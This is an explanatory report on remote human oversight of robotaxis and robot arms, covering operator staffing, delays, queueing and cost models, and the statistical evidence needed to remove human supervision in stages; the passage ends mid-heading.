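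Remote driving has a poor record so far. Motorhead found that a remote operator was driving in five of 43 Tesla crashes. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took over. These were probably the hardest situations, and a car that stays stuck can be a danger too. Still, about one crash in nine is a lot for something Tesla describes as rare and very slow. Motorhead found no such crash in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company.

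### What seven companies would not tell Markey

Markey's office compared the replies. The delays below cover sending a signal one way and don't include the time a person needs to think.

| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | advise | not given |
| May Mobility | suggest manoeuvres or approve the car's own proposals | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms back |
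| Nuro | give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | advise, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph | not given |
| Waymo | advise, or make a stopped car creep at 2 mph | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | advise, including suggesting a path | at worst 333 ms |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The companies answered that a self-driving car doesn't depend on a quick reply. That is convincing for a car waiting at a road closure, but less so if the remote agent is judging a scene from an outdated picture. Even then, a delay of a quarter of a second is short compared with the seconds the agent takes to answer.

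About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. The other companies use only staff in the United States and require them to hold American licences, except for a few people at Motional who can't get one because of a disability. Waymo replied that it trains its agents on local road rules, retests them every six months and keeps the most complex work in the United States. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, reviewed the programme in 2025. Good training could well cover more than a licence exam does, but mistakes about school buses are the kind that knowledge of American road rules should prevent.

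All seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo and Tesla called this information a trade secret. May Mobility said the numbers aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Waymo also argued that the raw count is not material, since its cars resolve most requests alone, and that requests per mile have fallen considerably. These are fair objections to a raw count, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude cabin checks and questions the car settled itself.

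Motional came closest to disclosing how often its cars need remote help. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and now about 6% do. This suggests that the company has largely solved that problem, but it doesn't show how often its cars need help overall. Cruise had been more open: its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in November 2023 that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time. The seven companies have chosen not to provide figures that would show whether they have done much better.

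On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate, but conceded that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important safeguard. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he was also drafting a bill. There was no federal standard for remote assistance at the time. Waymo's audit used the industry's own guidance from 2023, and Zoox's reply cites a California rule on training remote staff that was already in force.

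### Why counting disengagements failed

For years, California required every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to file an annual count of disengagements. A disengagement meant that the software failed and gave up control, or that the test driver had to take over for safety. Newspapers divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

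In the year to November 2022, Cruise reported one disengagement for about every 96,000 miles and Waymo one for about every 17,000. Cruise did more than five times as well on this measure, but it lost its permits within the following year.

The count depended heavily on each company's judgement of whether a takeover had been necessary for safety. It also depended on where the cars drove, just as a robot arm's intervention rate depends on its operating domain. Every event counted the same, whether the driver had prevented a collision or a slightly clumsy lane change.

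The measure's worst flaw was that it penalised caution. A company could improve its number by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

May Mobility's objection to publishing its figures is sound for the same reasons. But these faults mostly affect comparisons between companies. A company can learn a lot from its own count if it keeps the roads, the definition and the instructions to drivers the same.

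### Which lessons apply to robot arms

At first, the same person usually watches a robot and helps it. Robotaxi companies no longer have someone watch each car, but they still provide help. This works only because the car detects most of its own difficulties and can reach a safe state while it waits. A developer of robot arms should therefore test whether the arm requests help and stops safely before removing the person who watches it. A high unaided success rate isn't enough, because the arm may not detect the remaining failures.

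Companies can also introduce robot arms to one condition at a time, and withdraw them from a condition if problems appear. If a packing robot starts to break glass jars, the warehouse can give the jars back to human packers and leave the boxes to the robot. Waymo did the same when it gave up freeways but kept driving on streets. Robot makers could also follow Waymo in publishing how much work their machines have done. Without that figure, a list of failures is as hard to interpret as Cruise's 50 crashes. They should count harmless stops as well, because an arm that freezes safely across a conveyor belt holds up everyone behind it.

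Human advice will probably solve fewer problems for robot arms than for cars. A car can nearly always follow a path once it has one, but an arm often can't grasp a mug even after correctly selecting it. Arms will therefore need teleoperation for longer. Tesla's five crashes are only weak evidence against using it for arms, since a slow arm at a fenced-off bench is more likely to drop something than to hit someone.

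Driving also has a record of human performance that other jobs lack. IIHS could compare Waymo with 222 billion miles of human driving, but nobody has collected comparable figures on how often human packers break a jar or choose the wrong item. A developer who wants to show that a robot is as good as a person will have to measure how well people do the same work at the same bench.

A robot arm's ordinary mistakes are much quicker to measure than a car's serious crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash with a serious injury about once every five million miles, so a small fleet can drive for years with too few such crashes to measure its own rate. If an arm spoils one order in a hundred, its operators will know within days. This advantage disappears for a humanoid working near people, because the failure that matters most, falling onto someone, is rare. Its developers may have to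 wait as long as Waymo, which took 11 years to offer the public a ride without a driver.

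## What does human oversight cost, and how many robots can one person cover?

A robot arm that can stop safely and call for help doesn't need its own operator. How many robots one operator can cover depends mainly on how often each robot calls and how long each call lasts. Multiplying the two gives the load, the share of the operator's time that one robot uses. A robot that calls six times an hour, for a minute each time, has a load of 6 × 1/60 = 0.1.

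Ten such robots would keep one person busy every minute, which isn't workable because calls come at irregular times and people need pauses. Suppose the developer plans for operators to be busy 70% of the time and pays them $20 an hour. Then

robots per operator = 0.7 / 0.1 = 7,

cost per robot-hour = $20 × 0.1 / 0.7 = $2.86.

Halving the number or length of interventions doubles the number of robots one operator can cover to 14 and halves the cost to $1.43. If people control a robot for 3.6% of the time, as in Ultra's published shift, one operator could cover about 19.

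The length of an intervention should include the time the operator needs to understand the scene. Ten seconds of looking adds a sixth to a one-minute intervention and doubles a ten-second one. The calculation also assumes that software such as *Genie Centurion*'s Task Sentinel calls the operator when a robot needs help, so nobody has to watch the robots between interventions.

### Waiting for a free operator

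In the simplest queueing model, calls arrive at random, vary in length, and go to a single operator. If the operator is busy a fraction *u* of the time, the average wait is

wait = average length of a call × *u* / (1 − *u*).

If an operator is busy 50% of the time and calls average one minute, a robot waits an average of one minute for help. The wait rises to about 2.3 minutes when the operator is busy 70% of the time, and to nine minutes at 90%.

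This model assumes that calls arrive at the same rate no matter how many robots are stuck. In a fleet of seven, this overstates the call rate, because a stuck robot can't fail again until someone frees it. The next table accounts for this. Each robot calls once every ten minutes of running time and costs an assumed $10 an hour, whether it is running or not.

| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Average wait | Robots running on average | Total cost per hour of running |
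|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 19 s | 3.5 | $16.98 |
| 7 | 59% | 51 s | 5.9 | $15.23 |
| 8 | 66% | 65 s | 6.6 | $15.11 |
| 10 | 79% | 104 s | 7.9 | $15.28 |
| 14 | 94% | 231 s | 9.4 | $16.96 |

Eight robots per operator is cheapest, though anything from seven to ten costs nearly the same. Beyond that, the developer saves on wages but loses more to idle robots. If the operator earned $2 an hour instead of $20, the cheapest number would be four. A company may therefore have few robots per operator because its policy is poor or because its operators' wages are low.

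Operators answer calls much faster when they share a queue than when each looks after their own robots. In the same simple model, ten people who are each busy 70% of the time answer shared calls in about four seconds on average, instead of 2.3 minutes. A call waits only if all ten are busy, which happens 22% of the time, and then one of them soon finishes. The team could cover 90 robots instead of 70 and still answer in about 40 seconds, but each operator would then be busy 90% of the time, or 54 minutes of every hour.

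Sharing operators doesn't help when many robots fail together. Suppose a warehouse switches to slippery packaging and all 70 robots start calling for help twice as often. Ten operators can complete ten one-minute rescues a minute, which is now only enough to keep 50 robots running. About 20 will be standing still at any time until the packaging changes or more operators log in. To handle such peaks, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, calls in more people, moves work to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service, according to its letter to Senator Markey.

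If a shirt-folding robot does $10 worth of work an hour, waiting 2.3 minutes for a person to respond loses about 40 cents of work. But a car going 30 miles per hour would travel more than a mile in that time.

### Which robot to help first

When several robots are waiting, Smith's rule, a scheduling method from 1956, usually gives a better order than first come, first served. The operator divides the cost of each minute's delay by the time the job will take and starts with the highest result. Suppose robot A is blocking a conveyor at a cost of $3 a minute and needs three minutes of help, while robot B costs $2 a minute and needs one. The rule puts B first, so the delay costs 2 × 1 + 3 × 4 = $14, compared with 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 = $17 if A goes first.

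*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the rule to people answering questions from AI agents. The rule is optimal there if every answer takes equally long, only the person can supply it, and the agents have no other work to do while they wait. If an agent can search for the answer while it waits, the priorities change. Similarly, if a robot can retry a grasp while it waits, the operator may do better to leave it alone for a while.

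Helping a robot can also make the whole fleet better, because the correction becomes training data. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied how to assign people when all the robots share one policy that learns from every intervention. Their measure is the return on human effort:

return = (*M* / *N*) × total reward / (1 + total time spent helping),

where *N* is the number of robots and *M* the number of people. In their experiments the reward is the number of tasks completed. Apart from the 1, which prevents division by zero, this is the average output of a robot divided by the average time each person spends helping.

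The method gives each robot a priority score and sends free operators to the robots with the highest scores. Robots that have failed completely and need a reset come first, then robots in situations where the policy is uncertain, then robots that are likely to fail soon. Early in training, though, operators leave the failed robots where they are. With a bad policy, a reset robot soon fails again, while steering a robot that still works produces data that all the robots learn from.

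The main tests used 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors on three tasks: humanoid walking, four-legged walking and turning a cube in a robotic hand. The method's return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of other ways of assigning help. But the supervisors were programs, assumed to understand each scene perfectly and switch between robots instantly. When two people supervised four real arms pushing cubes, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason may be that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, which makes the policy seem uncertain even when it doesn't need help.

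The measure works for comparing methods with a fixed staff, which is how Hoque and colleagues used it, but it would be misleading for budgeting. It counts the time operators spend helping robots but not the time they spend waiting for calls. If a company doubled its staff while the robots' output and the total time spent helping stayed the same, its measured return would double, even though its wage bill had doubled too.

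Hoque (2024) argues in *Scalable Lifelong Imitation Learning for Robot Fleets* that on-demand help lets robots outnumber people by ten to one or more. Hoque also describes software that generates 1,000 or more artificial interventions from ten human ones, providing more training data for the same human effort. This doesn't shorten the current queue of robots waiting for help, but robots running the next policy could need human help less often.

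### Shorter and simpler interventions

A developer can also reduce the operator's load by making each intervention quicker. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot that travels on pavements, like the ones that deliver food. The operator types a short instruction, draws a rough path on the video or gives an arrow for speed and direction. The model then does the driving, so the operator doesn't steer with a joystick.

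The researchers first tested the idea on recorded video. Software judged when a person would have to take over, and the researchers assumed each takeover lasted two seconds. Replacing direct control with instructions cut takeovers by more than 44%. Their figures imply that the share of time under human control fell from about 19% to 10%, so one operator could cover seven robots, up from between three and four. But drivers take longer than two seconds on average just to begin a takeover, so the real load would probably be higher in both cases.

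Ma and colleagues then drove a real robot about 2.8 kilometres over 16 routes. People controlled it for 1.73% of the time, compared with between 9.7% and 16.9% for three other navigation models. By the load formula, one operator could cover 40 robots. But the same test recorded 17 emergency interventions per 100 metres, or about one every six metres, and nobody can look after 40 robots that need help that often. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. At a walking pace of a metre per second, each intervention would have lasted about a tenth of a second, so one of the measures probably counts something other than ordinary takeovers.

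Another approach is to divide the human work between specialists. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people ran 12 real robot arms during training. A floor operator walks among the robots, resets the objects and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs a takeover. A seated teleoperator with a VR headset then controls whichever robot the system connects. The key presses also train a model that predicts when a takeover is necessary.

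The robots reached success rates of 80 to 95% on four tasks. At $20 an hour per person, supervision would cost $3.33 per robot-hour. One reason for dividing the work is that teleoperators need weeks or months of training to become skilled. In a test-tube task, for example, they must learn to slow down before inserting the tube and to lift it high enough to clear the hole. A company would waste that skill by having the same person pick up fallen tubes.

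### How many people companies use

In February 2026, Waymo had 70 remote agents for 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per agent. That overstates how many cars an agent covers at once, because many of the cars are parked or charging. Waymo reports driving more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If the cars average 15 to 20 miles per hour, between 1,200 and 1,600 are moving at any moment, or 17 to 23 per agent.

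This also sets an upper limit on the figure that Waymo wouldn't give Markey. If each agent helps one car at a time, 70 agents can help at most about 4 to 6% of the moving cars at once. The true share must be lower, since agents are sometimes free and some deal with crashes and the police. It could still be close to the 2 to 4% that Cruise reported in 2023, so the staffing alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did.

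Whatever the share, the help costs little per ride. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Over 400,000 weekly rides, that comes to 106 seconds of paid time per ride, or about 59 cents at $20 an hour. Half the agents are in the Philippines, so Waymo probably pays less.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly because of worries about taxi drivers' jobs. The ratio under that rule therefore reflected the legal limit rather than the cars' abilities. The AV Market Strategist, a newsletter quoted by Human Progress, says the rule has since loosened. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported one operator for 20 cars in early 2025 and aimed for one for 30 by the end of that year. The newsletter treats Waymo's 43 cars per operator as a big lead, but if Pony.ai counts only cars in service, the two companies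 may be about level.

The clearest case outside driving is Telexistence, a Tokyo company whose robots restock drinks in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores. About 60 workers in Manila monitor the robots. Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that the workers step in about 4% of the time. Aruco reports that one person can supervise up to about 50 robots.

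Those two numbers are consistent if 4% is a share of drinks handled, but not if it is a share of working time, because 50 robots would then need two people helping without a break. A robot that shelves 40 bottles an hour would need help 1.6 times an hour. At 30 seconds each time, 50 robots would keep one person busy for 40 minutes of the hour. If the 60 workers are the whole staff and cover all hours, about 12 are on duty at a time. With one robot per store, each worker on duty would cover 25 robots, about half the advertised maximum.

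### The operators' work and pay

The Manila operators earn between $250 and $315 a month, or about $1.45 to $1.80 an hour for full-time work. Astro Robotics' *VR Operator*, a 2023 advert for these jobs, lists comfort with virtual reality and call-centre experience among the qualifications. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* compares the operators' pay with a Japanese minimum wage of nearly $2,400 a month. That figure looks too high, since Tokyo's minimum of roughly 1,200 yen an hour comes to little more than half as much, but the gap is still large. In the United States, an advert for a humanoid operator on Inference Jobs offers $30 an hour. The job involves shifts of eight hours or more on one's feet and some lifting of up to 50 pounds.

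Much of the work is dull. In the Manila office, someone occasionally puts on a headset to recover a dropped can, according to a Rest of World description quoted by Human Progress. Fernando Flores, who trains robots in California, may spend eight hours pouring the same cup of coffee. "The repetitiveness, it can cause some discomfort," Flores says in the Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job*. Flores's employer, Encord, sells the recordings. It plans to open a centre for remote operators in California, learn where robots fail, and then perhaps move the jobs abroad or to the Midwest. The Manila workers may instead lose their jobs to automation, because Telexistence gives their recordings to a company building robots that won't need remote operators.

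Robotaxi companies give more detail about working conditions. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and records its agents' screens. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. Interiano describes 12-hour shifts at Aurora, three or four days a week. These rules also affect cost, because rested operators make fewer mistakes but a company needs more operators.

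### Costs missing from the wage

The $2.86 figure leaves out a lot. The next table adds other costs for the same seven robots per operator, each working 333 hours a month, or about two shifts a day. The amounts are invented but plausible. The training time is the roughly 60 days that Motional reports, counted as paid eight-hour days. The operator is assumed to leave after a year.

| Cost | Assumption | Per robot-hour |
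|---|---|---|
| Operator's wage | $20 an hour | $2.86 |
| Payroll taxes, breaks and supervisors | 40% of the wage | $1.14 |
| Training | $9,600 over 1,700 working hours | $0.81 |
| Network | $100 a month per robot | $0.30 |
| Site visits | one a month per robot, $150 each | $0.45 |
| Damage | one $20 item every 40 hours | $0.50 |
| **Total** | | **$6.06** |

The total is more than twice the wage. Site visits could easily become the largest cost after wages, since a robot that needs a technician every week instead of every month would add another $1.50 an hour. Technicians have to visit because a remote operator can't replace a torn suction cup or pick up a bottle that has rolled under a shelf.

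Idle operator time costs the most per robot in small fleets. A customer with one robot and its own operator pays $20 an hour in wages, even if the robot needs help for only six minutes of that hour. Covering nights makes this worse. On May Mobility's schedule, which leaves just under seven hours of active work per shift, staffing one seat around the clock takes about five people. A supplier can avoid most of the waste by sharing operators among many customers, as long as the operators can learn every customer's products and rules.

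Operators' corrections can be used as training data, which offsets some of the cost of oversight. Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of recordings. If corrections were worth a tenth of that to a developer, an operator who is busy 70% of the time would produce $70 worth an hour, well above the operator's wage. This holds only while the corrections contain something the model has not already learned.

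### When a helped robot is cheaper than a worker

Let *W* be the full hourly cost of a worker, *c* the cost of the robot and *h* the cost of human help. Let *v* be the robot's output as a share of the worker's, counting time lost to waiting and rescues. The robot is cheaper per task if

(*c* + *h*) / *v* < *W*.

Suppose the worker costs $25 an hour and the robot $10, with the other costs as in the last table. The next table shows how many one-minute interventions an hour the robot can need before the worker becomes cheaper.

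| Robot's output compared with the worker's | Most interventions per hour |
|---|---|
| 100% | 17 |
| 70% | 8 |
| 50% | 1 or 2 |
| 40% | none: the worker is always cheaper |

A slow robot can tolerate few human interventions. Raising its output from 50% to 70% of a human worker's offsets about six extra interventions an hour, so a developer may gain more from a faster policy than from a more reliable one.

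Hiring remote operators abroad can make a robot cheaper than a worker, even if the robot needs a person in control all the time. With an American operator on the table's terms, such a robot costs about $45 an hour, far more than the worker. With an operator abroad at $3 an hour including overheads, it costs about $14, and is cheaper than the worker once it reaches 57% of the worker's output. It could therefore make money without any autonomy. Gatsby has already cleaned an American home with an operator in Mexico, according to the Miami Herald.

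For humanoids, the cost of the robot is often a larger obstacle than the cost of oversight. Agility's planned rent of $8,500 a month comes to about $25 an hour over two shifts, which equals the worker's entire cost before paying anyone to answer the robot's calls for help. Running the robot almost nonstop would lower the rent to about $12 an hour, but someone would then also have to be on call all night.

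## When is there enough evidence to remove the human?

A developer who wants to stop paying someone to be on call has to predict how the robot would perform without that person. The robot's past performance isn't direct evidence of this, because it had human help.

### What supervision hides

Suppose a packing robot has worked under supervision for six months without breaking anything. Its policy may be that good, or operators may have stepped in each time it was about to drop a jar, in which case nobody knows how many it would have broken. Six months may also be too short for a rare, serious failure to have happened.

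A record built under human supervision is easy to misread. Tesla, for example, concludes from collision figures for its supervised driving system that the system is about seven times safer than an average driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that those figures measure the car and its supervising driver together, and that the comparison includes many older cars with no safety technology.

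Supervision can also make a policy look worse than it is, because an operator who sees a grasp going wrong usually won't wait to see whether the robot tries again. In the earlier example, the operator helped with 20 of the shift's 400 orders, which put the unaided success rate at 95% at best. If the robot would have recovered on its own in 12 of those 20, it could have finished up to 98% of the orders alone.

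Some interventions may cause failures. *Body and Soul* ran the same scenes with a policy alone and with a language model supervising it. The pair succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, but failed in 11 that it had solved alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. Chance may explain some of these 11 failures, since a policy doesn't behave identically on every run.

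Takeover logs are also a poor guide to when the policy failed, because they record when a person became worried enough to act. They don't show whether the policy would have failed without the takeover. To train a failure detector from such logs, *ValueFormer* (2026) assumes that the failure began 1.5 seconds before the operator took over, and discards the 3.5 seconds before that as ambiguous.

### Finding out what would have happened

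Waymo tried to recover the hidden failures by replaying takeovers in simulation. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel, plus 65,000 driverless miles. For each takeover, they worked out what the car would have done:

1. The simulator starts with the car's position and speed at the moment of takeover, and runs the same version of the driving software on the recorded sensor data.
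2. It compares the simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If the paths overlap, a model of human reactions replaces the recording. A driver behind the car, for example, would have braked if the car had braked.
4. If the simulation still ends in contact, the researchers grade its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

More than 99.9% of the takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest produced 29 simulated contacts, in addition to the 18 that actually happened. The real record alone would have left out most of these 47 contacts, including five of the eight serious enough to set off an airbag.

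Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. Their model gives one reaction to each situation, whereas real drivers vary. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) adds that the company doesn't think either simulation or driving is enough by itself to support a confident decision that a car is ready.

Replays are probably harder to trust for robot arms. A simulator of a packing bench has few people to predict, but it has to model contact accurately, because a slight error in friction can change whether a simulated jar slips. Waymo's simulations also had to cover only a few seconds after each takeover, whereas a misplaced corner may not spoil a folded shirt until a minute later. I expect replay to work better for an arm reaching towards the wrong bottle than for one losing its grip.

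Where mistakes are harmless, the developer can let them continue to see how often the robot recovers without help. When a shirt-folding robot has trouble, software could choose at random whether the operator helps at once or waits 30 seconds. The choice has to be random because operators would probably choose to wait in the easy cases. If the robot recovers in 60 of 100 cases where the operator waits, the true recovery rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If it recovers in 6 of 10, the true rate could be between 26% and 88%.

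### How many clean trials are enough?

Once the robot works without help, at least in a test, the developer can put a limit on its failure rate. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

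A robot that completes twenty trials without failing could still fail in up to about 14% of trials, or one in seven. If its failure rate were higher than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of trials at 10 to 60.

To show that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 orders, the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials, or 100 hours at two minutes each. A failure during the test raises the number:

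| Failures in the test | 95% upper limit | Trials needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 4,750 | 158 hours |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 6,300 | 210 hours |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 7,750 | 258 hours |

The developer has to choose a row before starting the test. Planning for 3,000 trials, then extending to 4,750 after one failure, 6,300 after a second, and so on, gives a bad robot more chances to pass. If the robot's true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, a developer who extends the test up to three times will pass it about 11% of the time, rather than 5%.

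The assumption that failures are independent is a bigger problem. Suppose that one shift in 20 brings a delivery in slippery packaging, and that the robot fails on 5% of the orders in that shift and on none in the others. Its average failure rate is 2.5 in 1,000, well over the limit. If its failures were independent, it would have almost no chance of completing 3,000 orders without one. But 100 hours is only 12 or 13 shifts, and slightly more than half of such tests would include no slippery delivery, and so no failures. Spreading the 3,000 orders over several months and sites would give much better evidence for the same number of robot-hours.

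### Harms too rare to test

A single failure rate also counts minor and severe mistakes equally. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers grade failures by severity instead. The table gives an example for the packing robot. The tolerable rates are invented, and the times are for one robot that packs 30 orders an hour.

| Failure | Tolerable rate | Clean orders needed | Time |
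|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stops and waits for help | 1 in 50 | 150 | 5 hours |
| Broken or wrong item | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Damage to the packing station | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Serious injury | 1 in 30 million | 90 million | 3 million hours |

The first two tests are practical. The last would take 100 robots more than five years at 16 hours a day, and it would expose people to the danger that the developer hasn't yet ruled out. Sinha and colleagues therefore call real-world safety testing "unsafe by definition" and expect developers to rely heavily on simulation and other offline tests.

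Another way is to break the harm into parts that are common enough to measure. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) multiplies three quantities: how often someone is exposed, how likely a dangerous event is during that exposure, and how likely the person is to be unable to avoid it. Suppose a humanoid falls once in 1,000 hours, someone is close enough to be hit 1% of the time, and half of those people wouldn't get clear. Then it hits someone about once in

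1,000 × 100 × 2 = 200,000 hours.

The developer can count the robot's falls in an empty hall and use cameras to count how often people come near. To reach a rate of one fall within reach of a person per million hours, the site could limit access so that people are within reach only 0.2% of the time.

The multiplication works only if each figure holds under the right conditions. If people sometimes bump into the robot, it will fall more often when someone is near, and the count of falls from the empty hall will be too low. Near misses help to check this, because a fall that misses someone by a metre is much more common than one that hits and is evidence about the same danger.

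### Comparing two policies

Finding out whether a new policy is better than the old one also takes more trials than people expect. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) calculates that distinguishing two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points takes 57 matched pairs of trials. With 20 trials of each policy, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that a policy leading by 18 points is the worse one.

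Snyder and colleagues have a method that lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, without the penalty for repeated looks described above. It works like a series of bets. Each policy gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the task it completes. The evidence *E* starts at 1, and after each pair of trials the software updates it:

*E* ← *E* × (1 + ξ × (score of new policy − score of old policy)),

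where ξ, the size of the bet, is between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier trials. If ξ stays at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies *E* by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. The tester declares the new policy better once *E* reaches 20. If it isn't better, *E* has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Eight wins with no losses would be enough.

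The method needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests, on data from more than 4,500 trials with real robots and 2,000 in simulation. Part of the reduction comes from giving partial credit, since a robot that completes 90% of a task before failing is clearly better than one that never moves.

Simulation can also reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to get a valid range for real performance. One method is to run some scenes both in simulation and on the real robot, then use the difference to correct the simulated success rate. If a policy succeeds in 92% of 10,000 simulated scenes, but its simulated success rate is five points higher than its real one on the 100 scenes run both ways, the corrected estimate is 87%. *Learning Dexterous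 Manipulation* estimates that this kind of correction can reduce the number of real trials by up to a quarter when simulation and reality agree closely, but doesn't reduce it at all when they don't.

### When the policy or the site changes

The 3,000 clean orders are evidence only about the version of the policy that packed them, at the sites where it did so. Once the developer retrains the policy on corrections from those sites, the count strictly starts again from zero. If one robot works 100 hours a week and its developer retrains it weekly, its record will never establish a failure rate much below 1 in 1,000. Fifty robots could complete the same number of orders in two hours, but those two hours might not include a slippery delivery.

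Retraining can make a robot worse at one task while improving it at another. In a test of *F4R* (2026), a method that retrains a policy on its own failures, the robot's success at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50% after one round, while its success at putting fruit in a basket rose from 65% to 100%. After the second round, it succeeded 90% of the time with the cup and 95% with the fruit. A developer who released the first update because of the fruit results would have had a robot that was worse at placing cups.

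*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that tests every retrained policy before adopting it. A language model runs the robot and can use the learned policy or scripted movements. During a trial period, for the skills that retraining was meant to improve, the model tries the new policy first and switches to the old policy or a script if the new one fails.

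This fallback hides failures just as a human operator does, because the task can succeed after the new policy has failed. Robo-COP therefore also checks each skill separately. It adopts the new policy only if

- the share of tasks completed hasn't dropped by more than a set margin;
- skills that earlier updates improved haven't got worse by more than a set margin;
- the new policy itself performs the target skills properly.

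A new policy can be rejected early but adopted only at the end of the trial. If it was used too little to judge, the old policy stays.

Across ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP rejected 5 of the 12 new policies. Robo-COP succeeded in 73.8% of the final tests, compared with 65.8% for a version that retrained on a fixed schedule and adopted every new policy, and 64.8% for one that never retrained. Most of the benefit of retraining therefore depended on choosing when to retrain and which policies to keep. On a real arm, one adopted update raised success from 35% to 70%. In a separate test, the researchers made an update that Robo-COP had skipped, and success was 20% instead of 40%. Each of these last four percentages comes from only 20 trials, so the second difference could be chance.

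The trial period on the real arm lasted ten attempts, which is enough to catch a severe drop in performance but not a moderate one. If an update lowers a policy's success rate from 95% to 80%, the policy still has about a 38% chance of failing at most once in ten attempts.

A developer can catch more problems by checking an update in two steps, starting with a regression test, in which the new policy repeats tasks that earlier versions could do. Waymo adds each disengagement to a library of scenarios and tests later software on it. A robot company could do the same with every dropped jar, though it should keep some cases secret from the people who train the policy, who might otherwise tune it to the test.

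The next step is a trial release on a few robots, with an operator watching. Suppose the old policy spoils 1 order in 1,000, and the developer will withdraw the new one if it spoils four or more of its first 1,000. Five robots can pack 1,000 orders in under seven hours. If the new policy is just as good as the old one, the chance of withdrawing it by mistake is about 2%. If it is five times worse, the chance of catching it is about 74%. Because the trial would miss a policy this bad about a quarter of the time, the developer has a reason to widen the release gradually even after a good first day.

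### A rule for withdrawing the human in stages

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes an order for the tests. Developers first try the policy on recorded or simulated situations, including hostile ones, and then on real hardware with harmless materials and cautious limits. Next, they give the robot limited tasks under expert supervision, with stopping conditions written in advance. They then deliberately cause faults, such as disagreements between sensors. The robot should work unattended for longer periods only after these tests.

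*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* adds a statistical condition. A robot should advance only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate is above what the job requires and the upper confidence limit on its rate of safety violations is below what the developer can accept. Otherwise, the developer collects more data or changes the robot.

For the packing robot, a rule along these lines could look as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

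| Stage | What people do | Conditions for entering | Conditions for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched | One operator watches each robot and can take over | Policy passes the simulated and recorded scenes; protective stop works in every bench test | Stop work after any injury or failed stop |
| On call | Operators answer calls from several robots; reviewers check the recordings | 3,000 orders with no failure that the robot didn't report; safe stop after every deliberate fault | Four unreported failures within 1,000 orders, or any injury or failed stop |
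| Alone for a shift | Staff clear stuck robots between shifts | 3,000 orders at this site with no broken or wrong items and no help; few enough stops to keep up with the work | Four spoiled orders within 1,000, or any injury or failed stop |

The conditions for the second stage test whether the robot detects its own failures and stops safely. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends testing whether monitors, limits, backup controllers and brakes work together when something breaks, as well as whether the robot can do its job.

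A retrained policy would go through the regression test and trial release before the other robots got it. A robot handling a new kind of product would go back under observation for that product only. The developer should set all these conditions in advance, because after a failure people can always find a reason to treat it as an exception.

The rule can't settle the question of serious injury, which depends on the layout, speed limits and protective stops, and on whether the developer's estimate of exposure is right.

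### GXO's conditions for 1,000 humanoids

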